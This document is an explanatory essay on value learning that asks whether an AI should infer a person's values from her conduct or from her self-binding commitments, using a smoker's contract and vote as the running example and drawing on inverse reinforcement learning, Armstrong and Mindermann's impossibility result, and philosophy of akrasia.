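# Self-binding laws and commitments as evidence of human values in value learning

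## The question and the argument for trusting commitments

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, instead of starting from a goal its designers fixed in advance. The evidence includes what people do and the rules and promises they use to restrain themselves, such as constitutions, laws and private contracts. These two kinds of evidence often conflict, so anyone who builds a value learner has to decide how much weight to give each.

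A woman smokes a pack a day. In January she signed a contract under which she forfeits $500 if a test in June finds nicotine in her blood, and in the spring she voted for a ban on smoking in her town. The AI assistant that manages her shopping knows all this, and her last pack is nearly empty. Her purchases suggest that she values smoking, in which case the assistant should order more. But if it goes by the contract and the vote, she values being free of cigarettes, and it should order nothing or perhaps remind her of the June test. Which of these should the assistant conclude she values?

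In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) begin with almost the same example, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They point out that a model could predict this person's actions very well without identifying what the person values.

### How a machine infers values from behavior

The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the "primary paradigm" of value learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and adjusts a system until its behavior earns a high score. IRL works in reverse and infers a reward function that would account for a person's observed behavior (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). That function represents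 mathematically what the person values.

Economists had a similar idea earlier, called revealed preference, which is a preference that an observer attributes to someone because of what she chose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect this idea to IRL and distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use a reward function that misdescribes the driver's aims, as long as the robot drives like the driver. Someone who wants to know what a person cares about needs the function to be right, because a perfect copy of the smoker would smoke whether or not the smoker values smoking.

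Nobody can get from actions to values without a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how an agent's values turn into actions, including its errors. The most common one in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticize. It treats people as maximizers who slip at random. The probability of a choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility:

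P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is how much the person wants each outcome, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and her chance of error approaches zero as β grows.

If the smoker gives in to 95 cravings out of 100 and β is 1, the model assigns smoking a utility ln(95/5), or about 2.9, higher than abstaining. Her contract attaches a $500 penalty to smoking and offers her nothing in return, so under this model signing it can only be a mistake. If the learner instead assumes that a cigarette within reach tempts her out of proportion to what she thinks it is worth, the same actions imply that signing was sensible and smoking is the mistake.

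The relevant contrast is between conduct and precommitment. Conduct means everyday choices among the options at hand. Precommitment means restricting one's own later options, or making them less attractive, in order to control one's later choice. Its collective counterpart is a self-binding law, which is a law or constitutional rule that restrains the people or body that adopted it. "Behavior" in the widest sense covers both sides of the dispute, because signing and voting are also things people do.

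Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and ratings, and seldom from observing what people buy. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and lists legal and government resources and community sites among the main sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, reports an amount of text in the same range and includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning."

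Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe how such data works. Paid workers compare a model's possible answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a score, and the language model then trains to score well. In a variant, a language model makes the comparisons under the guidance of a short written "constitution," and Anthropic describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as aiming at the values in a document of that name. (Such a constitution is a set of principles for a model's behavior. It is no self-binding law of a people.)

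Training on human ratings relies on the logic of revealed preference. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it assumes, as IRL does, that people's choices roughly maximize some reward. A current model has already absorbed a vast record of conduct and many statutes, so the evidence is now available, but how to weigh it remains an open question.

### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting commitments runs as follows.

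1. Conduct alone does not determine what a person values.
2. People sometimes act against their own values.
3. When someone binds herself at a cost, she shows which side of her inner conflict she endorses.
4. Laws and constitutions are acts of self-binding by a society.
5. The record of human conduct leans toward the worse.

Therefore a value learner should give self-binding more weight than behavior.

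A person's behavior does not settle what they value, because different motives can lead to the same act. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Observing more behavior does not always resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior cannot determine a reward function without normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which choices or judgments reflect a person's values. These points leave room for another kind of evidence, but they do not yet give a reason to choose commitments.

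Ben's problem, if he has one, is a false belief, but the smoker knows what cigarettes do to her, judges that it would be best to stop, and lights up anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Where it is common, behavior is misleading evidence of values, not merely inconclusive. A learner that treats every lapse as random error will become more confident in the wrong answer with each pack she buys.

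Precommitment is supposed to break the tie, and Evans and colleagues use a small model to show how. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes close to a donut store, and ends up eating there. Beth has similar preferences but foresees this, so she takes a longer route. Barring a random error or a mistake about which places are open, her detour is hard to explain unless she wants the cafe and expects to be tempted. In another example, an agent eats donuts on two outings out of three. A learner that models temptation still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, while one that omits temptation infers a preference for donuts, so the less frequent choice can be the better guide to what the agent prefers. A defender of commitments would interpret the smoker's contract in the same way as Beth's detour, except that the contract also has a price.

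The argument's claims about law depend on extending it from individuals to whole peoples. On this view, a constitution that forbids the government to jail its critics resembles the smoker's contract on a larger scale, because citizens use it when calm to rule out what they expect to want when angry. Someone could accept this account of the contract but reject it for the constitution. The argument would then support paying attention to private pledges, but the smoker's vote for the ban would need some other defense.

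The claim about the record concerns which behavior gets written down, so it would hold even if everyone had perfect self-control. Newspapers, court files and online quarrels describe theft and cruelty in detail, but hardly anyone writes it down when a neighbor returns a borrowed ladder. A system that learns from such material may draw the cynical inference that people value selfish or harmful ends. The same body of text also contains laws against theft and cruelty, which a defender of commitments would use to correct that inference.

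### Three readings of the conclusion

"More weight" is vague, and people who agree with the five premises may still want different things from a value learner.

On the mildest reading, commitments are additional evidence, which the learner weighs case by case. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between "she wants to quit" and "she wants to go on smoking," her daily smoking is four times as likely if she wants to go on, and her contract is ten times as likely if she wants to quit. If the two observations are independent given what she wants, the odds that she wants to quit are 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent. If people sign such contracts lightly, so that hers is only twice as likely if she wants to quit, the odds fall to 2 to 4, or about 33 percent. This reading doesn't determine whether ten or two is the right figure.

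Commitments can also provide evidence of values that people have never had occasion to show in their conduct. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to act on that value, and most people are in the same position with most catastrophes. A treaty banning a weapon that no army has used gives a learner evidence about the signatories' values that it could not get by observing armies.

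Calling commitments stronger evidence means that, as a rule, an act of self-binding should shift the odds further than the conduct that conflicts with it. This presumption can fail, and it would be weaker if there were signs that someone pressured the smoker into signing, or if she paid the forfeit for years without complaint and never signed again. The five premises are meant to support this reading, since they all concern what various acts reveal and their conclusion is a comparison.

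On the boldest reading, commitments have authority and override behavior, however much contrary behavior is observed. An assistant built this way would decline to help the smoker break the town's ban even if it were certain that she wanted to. This reading concerns who may decide, and the decision could bind the assistant even where it reflects nobody's deeper wishes. Several proposals lean in this direction without relying on the idea that self-binding reveals values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, rather than with anyone's preferences. All stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists designing systems to comply with legal rules from legitimate institutions as one of its research directions.

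Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, also wants AI to follow the shared normative systems of human societies, but considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient because norms keep changing. So even those who would give norms authority over preferences disagree about how much of that authority belongs to a written text. In any case, the five premises do not establish authority on their own. A defender would have to add a premise about legitimacy, explaining why this body's rule should bind these people.

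### The rival view

In the revealed preference tradition, by contrast, what people pay for is the evidence of what they value. The smoker keeps buying cigarettes and accepts the daily damage to her lungs, whereas her vote took ten minutes and she may have cast it to feel respectable. On this view, actions that involve a sacrifice deserve more trust than any declaration, and a law is often little more than a declaration. Legislators can be wrong about what their citizens want. They can pass a law for show and leave it unenforced, or use it to restrain a minority that never agreed to it. The town's ban will apply to many smokers who don't want to quit and voted against it.

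In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell includes a behavior-first position among his three principles for building AI: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." This principle can accommodate contracts. Russell develops it through what he calls assistance games, in which a human and a robot act together, the robot must serve the human's goals, and only the human knows what they are. People in such a game may act partly to teach the robot, and signing a contract in front of it could be a way to do so that takes little effort. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. Asking for it is far easier than getting up and making it several days in a row while a machine watches.

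Both camps can also cite what psychologists call the attitude–behavior gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, takes it as a warning against inferring values from actions, since circumstances and competing values can push people into acts that do not match what they care about. Those who trust actions that require sacrifice take the same gap as proof that statements alone are weak evidence of values.

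Yet both sides agree that an act is more credible when the person stands to lose something by it. The smoker's contract puts $500 at risk, so someone who distrusts declarations has reason to take it seriously even while dismissing the vote. The two sides disagree about whether the money she spends on cigarettes is a price she willingly pays for something she wants or an expense of a habit she is trying to break.

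## Why conduct alone does not fix what someone values

According to the first premise of the case for commitments, the smoker's assistant could collect evidence about her for years and still be unable to determine what she values. The mathematics of IRL supports this premise, but it also creates a problem for defenders of commitments, because signing a contract is itself conduct and so has the same limitation as evidence.

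### Running a behavioral model in reverse

A behavioral model turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backward from the policy to the reward function. If the model turns several reward functions into the same policy, the policy alone does not determine which one the agent has.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions fit an agent's policy even when the observer knows the entire policy and the agent makes no mistakes. In a university lecture on IRL, Martin gives the extreme case of a constant reward, which explains any policy. If every outcome were worth the same to the smoker, smoking would be optimal because nothing else she could do would be better. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy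 beats its alternatives by as much as possible, which is a sensible rule of thumb that they added themselves rather than derived from the data.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. More observation can remove some of the rest. If she has only smoked in a bar with friends, the assistant can wait and see whether she smokes alone.

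Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behavioral data may also omit things the original decision-maker could see, so that IRL infers misleading rewards. They tested a method for estimating the size of such gaps on data from intensive care, where a doctor may notice something that never reaches the chart. Similarly, a log of the smoker's purchases wouldn't show that she bought one of the packs for her brother.

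How much an observer can infer also depends on how much the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. Suppose the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks toward zero, where regret is the gap between what she got and what the best option would have given her. The observer can then learn which option is best for her, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she likes the others. Under the stronger assumption that she follows the Boltzmann model and that her own estimates approach the truth, the observer can also learn the sizes of the rewards.

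### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

All of this takes for granted that the observer has roughly the right behavioral model. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an observer who has to work out the model as well. They use the word "planner" for whatever leads from a person's reward function to her policy, including her skill, her biases and her lapses. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then a pair (p, R) fits the person when

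p(R) = π

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, so further observation would not help. Every reward function R still fits, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the smoker has two actions, smoking and abstaining, and always smokes. Three very different pairs predict this perfectly.

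| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Predicted action | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | +1 | −1 | Smoke | Order cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | +1 | Smoke | Keep cigarettes away |
| Reflex: smokes regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Smoke | Has no reason to do either |

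The assistant's choice depends on which reward is right, but her smoking is consistent with all of them. If it serves the wrong one of the two opposite rewards, it loses 2 points, the most it can lose. If it flips a coin, it still loses 1 point on average, whichever of the two is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that this holds generally: whatever a machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

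Opposite rewards can fit the same behavior even without supposing that the person is anti-rational, which nobody believes of the smoker. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, though Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is going by the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his manner has convinced her that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice acts rationally under both. Examining her brain might reveal whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, but only to someone who already knew what its parts represent.

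Adding the smoker's contract to the data does not determine what she values. Her policy covers every situation, so it might be "sign when someone offers a contract in January, and smoke when there is a pack at hand." A reflex planner can produce both acts. So can a rational planner whose reward function gives her one point for doing whatever she does in each situation. The impossibility result therefore applies to self-binding as much as to buying cigarettes.

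### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, does not eliminate the strange pairs. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Their argument starts from the fact that applying a planner to its reward function yields the policy. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The reflex pair is close to that minimum because it contains only the policy, an instruction to ignore rewards and a reward of zero. The pair that gives the smoker a point for whatever she does is nearly as short. Adding one minus sign to the planner and another to the reward function also turns a sensible pair into its opposite. Simplicity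 therefore gives the assistant almost no help in telling whether she wants to smoke or wants the reverse.

Limiting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. Requiring a simple reward function does not solve it either, because the reflex pair has the simplest one possible.

The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than these empty ones. A sensible pair would have to specify each human bias and its strength. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number let it affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to include judgments about what counts as a bias, and these vary. In one experiment, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. In another, some people changed their minds about which gamble was rational after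 hearing an argument.

This step can be challenged, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. The laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions, for example, may be the shortest description of its history. If human actions come from something like desires and biases, the sensible pair could also be close to the minimum. But that would not solve the problem of the pair in which both the planner and the reward function are negated. In physics, a law with a double negation makes the same predictions, so choosing it does no harm. A value learner sets the planner aside and acts on the reward function, so a wrong sign would make it work against the person it is meant to help.

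Some researchers have used Occam's razor to argue for explaining conduct without rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains conduct through norms that people absorb from the society around them, with no built-in drive to maximize anything. The paper concludes that this is simpler than reward-based theories, which need both a maximizing mechanism and a utility function for each context. Unlike the reflex planner, the theory still gives people preferences, which they construct from memory and social context as they go along. If the theory is right, IRL would be searching the smoker's conduct for a fixed reward function that she does not have.

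Choosing among pairs that fit equally well requires normative assumptions. The online essay *Normative assumptions* gives the example "stated regret is accurate." If the smoker puts out a cigarette and says she wishes she hadn't lit it, this assumption favors pairs in which smoking is a mistake. Without it, her remark is just more behavior that a reflex planner could also produce. The essay also notes that people sometimes lie or mislead, so a learner would need further assumptions about when to believe them.

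### Attempts to learn biases from data

Machine learning researchers have asked whether a system could learn people's biases from examples, so that nobody has to specify them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were fully rational, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn both how these simulated people planned and what they wanted.

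Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues relied on assumptions. They first trained one version of the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. They gave another version no rewards but started it out as a model of a rational planner, assuming that the agents were close to rational. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

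| Method | Share of available reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The version with neither aid recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, but it predicted their actions best. On new grids it predicted about 69 percent of their actions, compared with 61 percent for the version that started near rationality, and it came first for all twelve types of agent. So a system's success in predicting the smoker's purchases would not be evidence that it had understood her values.

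Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. For fully rational agents, an exact planning model obtained 98.1 percent of the reward, while the two learning methods obtained about 86 percent.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely removed this drawback by training a network to infer rewards from behavior without modeling the planner. It scored close to the maximum on the same grids for every type of agent. It also learned from gestures. After seeing a simulated robot arm only reach toward where an object should go, the system inferred rewards that trained another robot to close about 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with about 90 percent when training used the true rewards.

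This method needs many examples of behavior, each labeled with the correct reward, and the new behavior must come from the same source as the examples. In a simulator, the programmers know the rewards because they wrote them. For smokers, someone would have to label what thousands of people truly value. A labeler who trusted contracts would label them differently from one who trusted purchases, and the network would learn whichever labels it was given.

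### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a behavioral model and hope it is close enough. Whether small errors in the model matter depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But in their simulations of various biases, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors when certain conditions were likely to hold.

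Skalse and Abate proved a more discouraging result about the discount rate, which determines how quickly rewards lose value with delay. They measured the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that it is almost unrelated to the true one. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same applies to mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes. These are worst cases, and an ordinary person's behavior may be far from them. But the standard models also assume exponential discounting, whereas people seem to discount hyperbolically, so the models' error about discounting may not be small.

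*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more hopeful about errors in the assumed randomness of a person's choices. If the learner assumes a consistency of β and the true figure is β′, the person's choices fall short of the best by at most a fixed multiple of

(β′/β − 1)²

A 10 percent mismatch multiplies the constant by only 0.01, and a 20 percent mismatch by 0.04. The result assumes, though, that a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behavior. This assumption is reasonable for someone who is a little more careless than expected, but it rules out someone who wants the opposite of what she does.

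A learner with the wrong model may get no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined when the model is wrong, but may differ from the agent's. The smoker's assistant would have an exact figure for how much she values cigarettes, and nothing about the figure would show that it was wrong.

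The same risk arises in training language models on human ratings. This training assumes that raters choose rationally and, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) observes, that they judge in line with their long-term objectives. The standard approach also uses a single β for all ratings, which treats every departure from rationality as uniform noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that a learner gives less weight to ratings that probably reflect a bias, but someone still has to decide which ratings those are. For the smoker, a low β for choices she makes during a craving would discount the cigarettes, while a low β for New Year's resolutions would discount the contract.

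### Commitments, acts and the need for an assumption

Both sides can explain everything the smoker has done. A defender of commitments would say that she values being free of cigarettes, and that her planner works well when she is calm but fails when a pack is within reach. The other side would say that she values smoking, and that her planner works well at the shop counter but fails every January under pressure from fashion and her sister's nagging.

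Call these accounts A and B. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change one's confidence, gives

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = [P(record | A) / P(record | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both accounts predict the record equally well, the likelihood ratio for the record is 1, and the learner's odds between them do not change. "Commitments outrank acts" and "acts outrank commitments" are therefore both normative assumptions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot establish which is right. A learner that treats the contract as ten times as likely if the signer wants to quit as if she does not is already relying on an assumption about how people come to sign contracts.

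The accounts make different predictions. If her sister moved abroad and she signed again anyway, the nagging explanation would look weak. But someone defending it could replace it with another, perhaps that she enjoys feeling virtuous for an evening. Evidence can decide the matter only after both sides agree on limits to what a planner may be like.

*Humans have no values*, another online essay, reduces the problem to a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Even though the essay describes the machine's program in full, several reward functions are plausible. One could say the switch changes what the machine wants, or that it interferes with the machine's pursuit of the same thing. Cravings and the pressure to make resolutions pose the same puzzle.

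The first premise is therefore correct, but it supports the argument less than it may seem to, because it shows that contracts and votes need interpretation just as conduct does.

Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few minimal ones, combined with enough data, would let a machine work out the rest. A designer can rule out the anti-rational smoker, for example, without a complete theory of human nature. In the grid experiments, assuming that agents are roughly rational raised the share of reward from 2.6 to 86.4 percent, which gives their hope some support.

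Rough rationality does not decide between accounts A and B, however, because each describes a woman who is competent most of the time. A more specific assumption might, such as that people choose better when they are calm and know the facts. Many people would accept that, and it favors the contract if she signed it in those conditions. But it is different from assuming that commitments outrank acts. Suppose a man promises his church that he will stop seeing the man he loves, but keeps seeing him. Many people who side with the smoker's contract would side with this man's conduct, probably because of the pressure he was under or what he promised to give up. An assistant that always ranked promises above acts would misjudge what he values.

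## Acting against one's own judgment

The smoker's contract can correct what we infer from her purchases only if those purchases misrepresent her values. If she wants cigarettes more than she wants to be free of them, there is nothing to correct. So the argument for trusting commitments depends on its second premise, that people sometimes act against their own values. The standard example is akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment. Socrates denied that anyone does this, and some economists still come close to denying it.

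### Akrasia and its lookalikes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that much of the modern debate responds to a 1970 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. By Davidson's definition, a smoker acts akratically if she intentionally lights a cigarette, believes she could do something else, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

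Other people who buy a pack after signing such a contract may not fit this definition. One has changed his mind since January and now thinks smoking is worth the risk. Another has a compulsion and couldn't stop if he tried. A third says he ought to quit but means only that his doctor would say so, which is closer to hypocrisy than to weakness. Their shopping records could be identical to hers, but an assistant should order cigarettes for the man who changed his mind, and probably for the hypocrite. The purchases of the compulsive smoker and the akratic smoker are poor evidence of what they value.

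The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it if she can, so a person who seems to act against her judgment is either unable to follow it or insincere. J. L. Austin's example of a dinner guest makes this hard to believe. The guest takes two portions of an ice cream dessert that has only one for each person at the table. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or gobble. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

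In the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts the akratic person, who does what they think is bad, with the profligate, who pursues pleasure out of conviction. But he partly agrees with Socrates, who denied that people knowingly act against what is best. Aristotle thinks passion puts knowledge out of use, as sleep or drink does, so that people can still say the right words, but only as actors recite lines. If he is right, a smoker who says "I really must quit" while holding a lit cigarette gives weak evidence of what they judge best, and a contract to quit that they signed when calm would be better evidence.

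Davidson was certain that akrasia happens but saw that two plausible principles seem to rule it out. If the smoker judges that quitting would be better than smoking, she wants to quit more than she wants to smoke. And if she wants to quit more and believes she is free to do either, she will not intentionally smoke instead. Davidson's solution is that the smoker may judge quitting better "all things considered," meaning that her reasons taken together favor it, without concluding that quitting is better. Similarly, a detective can accept that the evidence points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect did it.

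Michael Bratman objected that some people do draw the further conclusion. In his example, Sam is drinking a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. He says outright that it would be best to abstain, but keeps drinking. If Sam is possible, one of Davidson's principles is false. Alfred Mele and others reject the tight link between judging and wanting, since a reward close at hand can attract a person more strongly than she thinks it should. The mathematical models of temptation are built on roughly this assumption.

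Richard Holton separates akrasia from weakness of will, which he defines as giving up a resolution made specifically to withstand a temptation. By this definition, the smoker is weak-willed even if she persuades herself on the way to the shop that one more pack is fine. Nick Heather treats addiction as a special kind of akrasia, in which people act against both their present judgment and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, because many addicts take drugs out of habit, sometimes without pleasure, and try very hard to abstain. The second premise holds on either account, because on both, taking the drug doesn't show that the person values it.

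A distinction Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971 may give a value learner a reason to side with the smoker's judgment over her craving. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes his two addicts, who both want to take a drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by the desire to abstain, while the "wanton" addict has no preference between the two desires. The smoker's contract looks like a written second-order volition, which would make her like the unwilling addict.

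### When the judgment is the mistake

We can use Frankfurt's theory to identify which side a person takes in her own conflict, but that side may not be the one that better reflects what she cares about. The second premise is about values, whereas akrasia is acting against one's judgment, and that judgment may be wrong.

In an example that Jonathan Bennett made famous, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he fails to do it and thinks less of himself. His judgment rests on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and leaves out his affection for Jim. A learner that gave Huck's judgment more weight than his conduct would infer that he values returning people to their owners. Aristotle discusses a similar case, in which Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, agrees to a deceitful plan and then abandons it because lying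 pains him.

Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse, against her own judgment. Arpaly argues that a person's best judgment "is just another belief," and that Emily acts rationally because quitting fits most of her other beliefs and desires.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has still reasoned badly, however well things turn out. They may be right, but a value learner's task is to infer what Emily cares about rather than to judge her reasoning, and her lapse may be the best evidence it has.

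Keeping a commitment can also go against what a person prefers. *Decisions Against Preferences* reports experimental evidence that people sometimes act on a commitment even though they rank another option higher, and concludes that this need not be unreasonable. A man who helps a friend move because he promised to may well have preferred to stay home. His conduct shows that he keeps promises, but a learner would be wrong to infer that he enjoys moving furniture.

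### The cynic's theory

All of this assumes the smoker's regret is sincere. A cynic would say that the drinker who claims he wants to stop doesn't mean it and really wants to drink.

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, defends this view with the basic economic distinction between what a person prefers and what she is able to do. Flu is a constraint because it reduces what a patient can do. Alcoholism, Caplan argues, is "an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods." The drinker gives up career and family for it as other people give up leisure for money. Few alcoholics admit to these priorities, Caplan argues, because expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions." He has also cited the low demand for commitment contracts in support of this theory.

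Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test to tell preferences from constraints. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop and preferred not to. A paralyzed man could not walk even at gunpoint, so his inability is a constraint. Milder incentives also work on drinkers and drug users. Caplan cites studies in which people bought less of a hard drug when its price rose, and others in which a high percentage of heavy users stopped altogether for a moderate payment.

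This evidence counts against the idea that addicts are helpless, but people can act against their own judgment without being helpless. Davidson's definition of akrasia covers only people who believe they could do otherwise, so an akratic smoker would also put out her cigarette at gunpoint. So although the test can identify compulsion, it can't distinguish a woman who prefers to smoke from one who smokes against her judgment.

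The test also has trouble with ordinary illness. A man with a broken foot might climb a flight of stairs to save his life, so the test would treat his usual avoidance of stairs as a mere preference, despite his injury. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two people who both work short hours, call in sick and lie in bed all day. Caplan attributes one case to preferences and the other to a constraint. Since their behavior is the same, Alexander concludes that Caplan is classifying them by his assumptions about the causes. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that a physical illness often changes both preferences and constraints. The flu may make him less willing to exercise, but it also lowers the maximum weight he can lift.

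Alexander had made a more general argument in 2009. On the ordinary view, the drinker really wants to stop, and something unconscious takes over his actions. On the cynic's view, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind makes up a false story about wanting to stop. Alexander pointed out that both views describe the same facts, in which the conscious mind produces the claims about wanting to stop and the unconscious mind produces the drinking. They differ only over which preference to call real, and no observation of the drinker will settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same difficulty arises for planners and rewards.

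Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can reason, respond to morality and have experiences. One objection is that this assumes the answer by identifying the person with the conscious part from the start. Another is that there is no such division. The drinker wants to drink and also wants people to think well of him, and saying one thing while doing another may be the best compromise he has found between two preferences of the same kind. If so, a learner should give weight to both rather than try to work out which is real.

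Some versions of the cynic's theory also probably don't fit the same facts. If regret were a conscious act to deflect blame, it should fade when nobody is watching. But people try to cure themselves of procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters feel guilty about cupcakes they eat alone. Some people who pretend to want to study also find that pretending feels different from wanting to study and failing. A cynic can accept all this by saying that the drinker has deceived himself, since a sincere belief makes a more convincing signal. The two theories become hard to tell apart only in this self-deception version.

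An observer could also consider which choice the person is happier with afterward. If someone feels much worse after an afternoon of idle browsing than after an afternoon of work, that is some reason to favor their plan to work. This approach also requires a normative assumption, that later feelings count for more than the choice at the time, but many people would find it easier to accept than a rule that always favors what people say or always favors what they do.

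Caplan concedes that a model of reversing preferences might fit a moderate drug user who "wants to quit," though he thinks it does not fit a heavy addict who only wants to be left alone. The smoker belongs in the first group, given her contract and her vote.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward approaches

The model Caplan has in mind is hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward t days away by

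1 / (1 + kt)

where k measures how impatient she is. Evans and colleagues give an example that works with k = 1. She can have $100 on some day or $110 the day after, and her preference depends on how far off the first payment is.

| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Neither |
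| 1 | 50.00 | 36.67 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

A month ahead, she would rather wait for the larger sum, but when the day comes she takes the smaller one, even though nothing has changed except the time. A k of 1 per day is far too steep for most people's choices about money, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, each time a chance to save arrives, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence.

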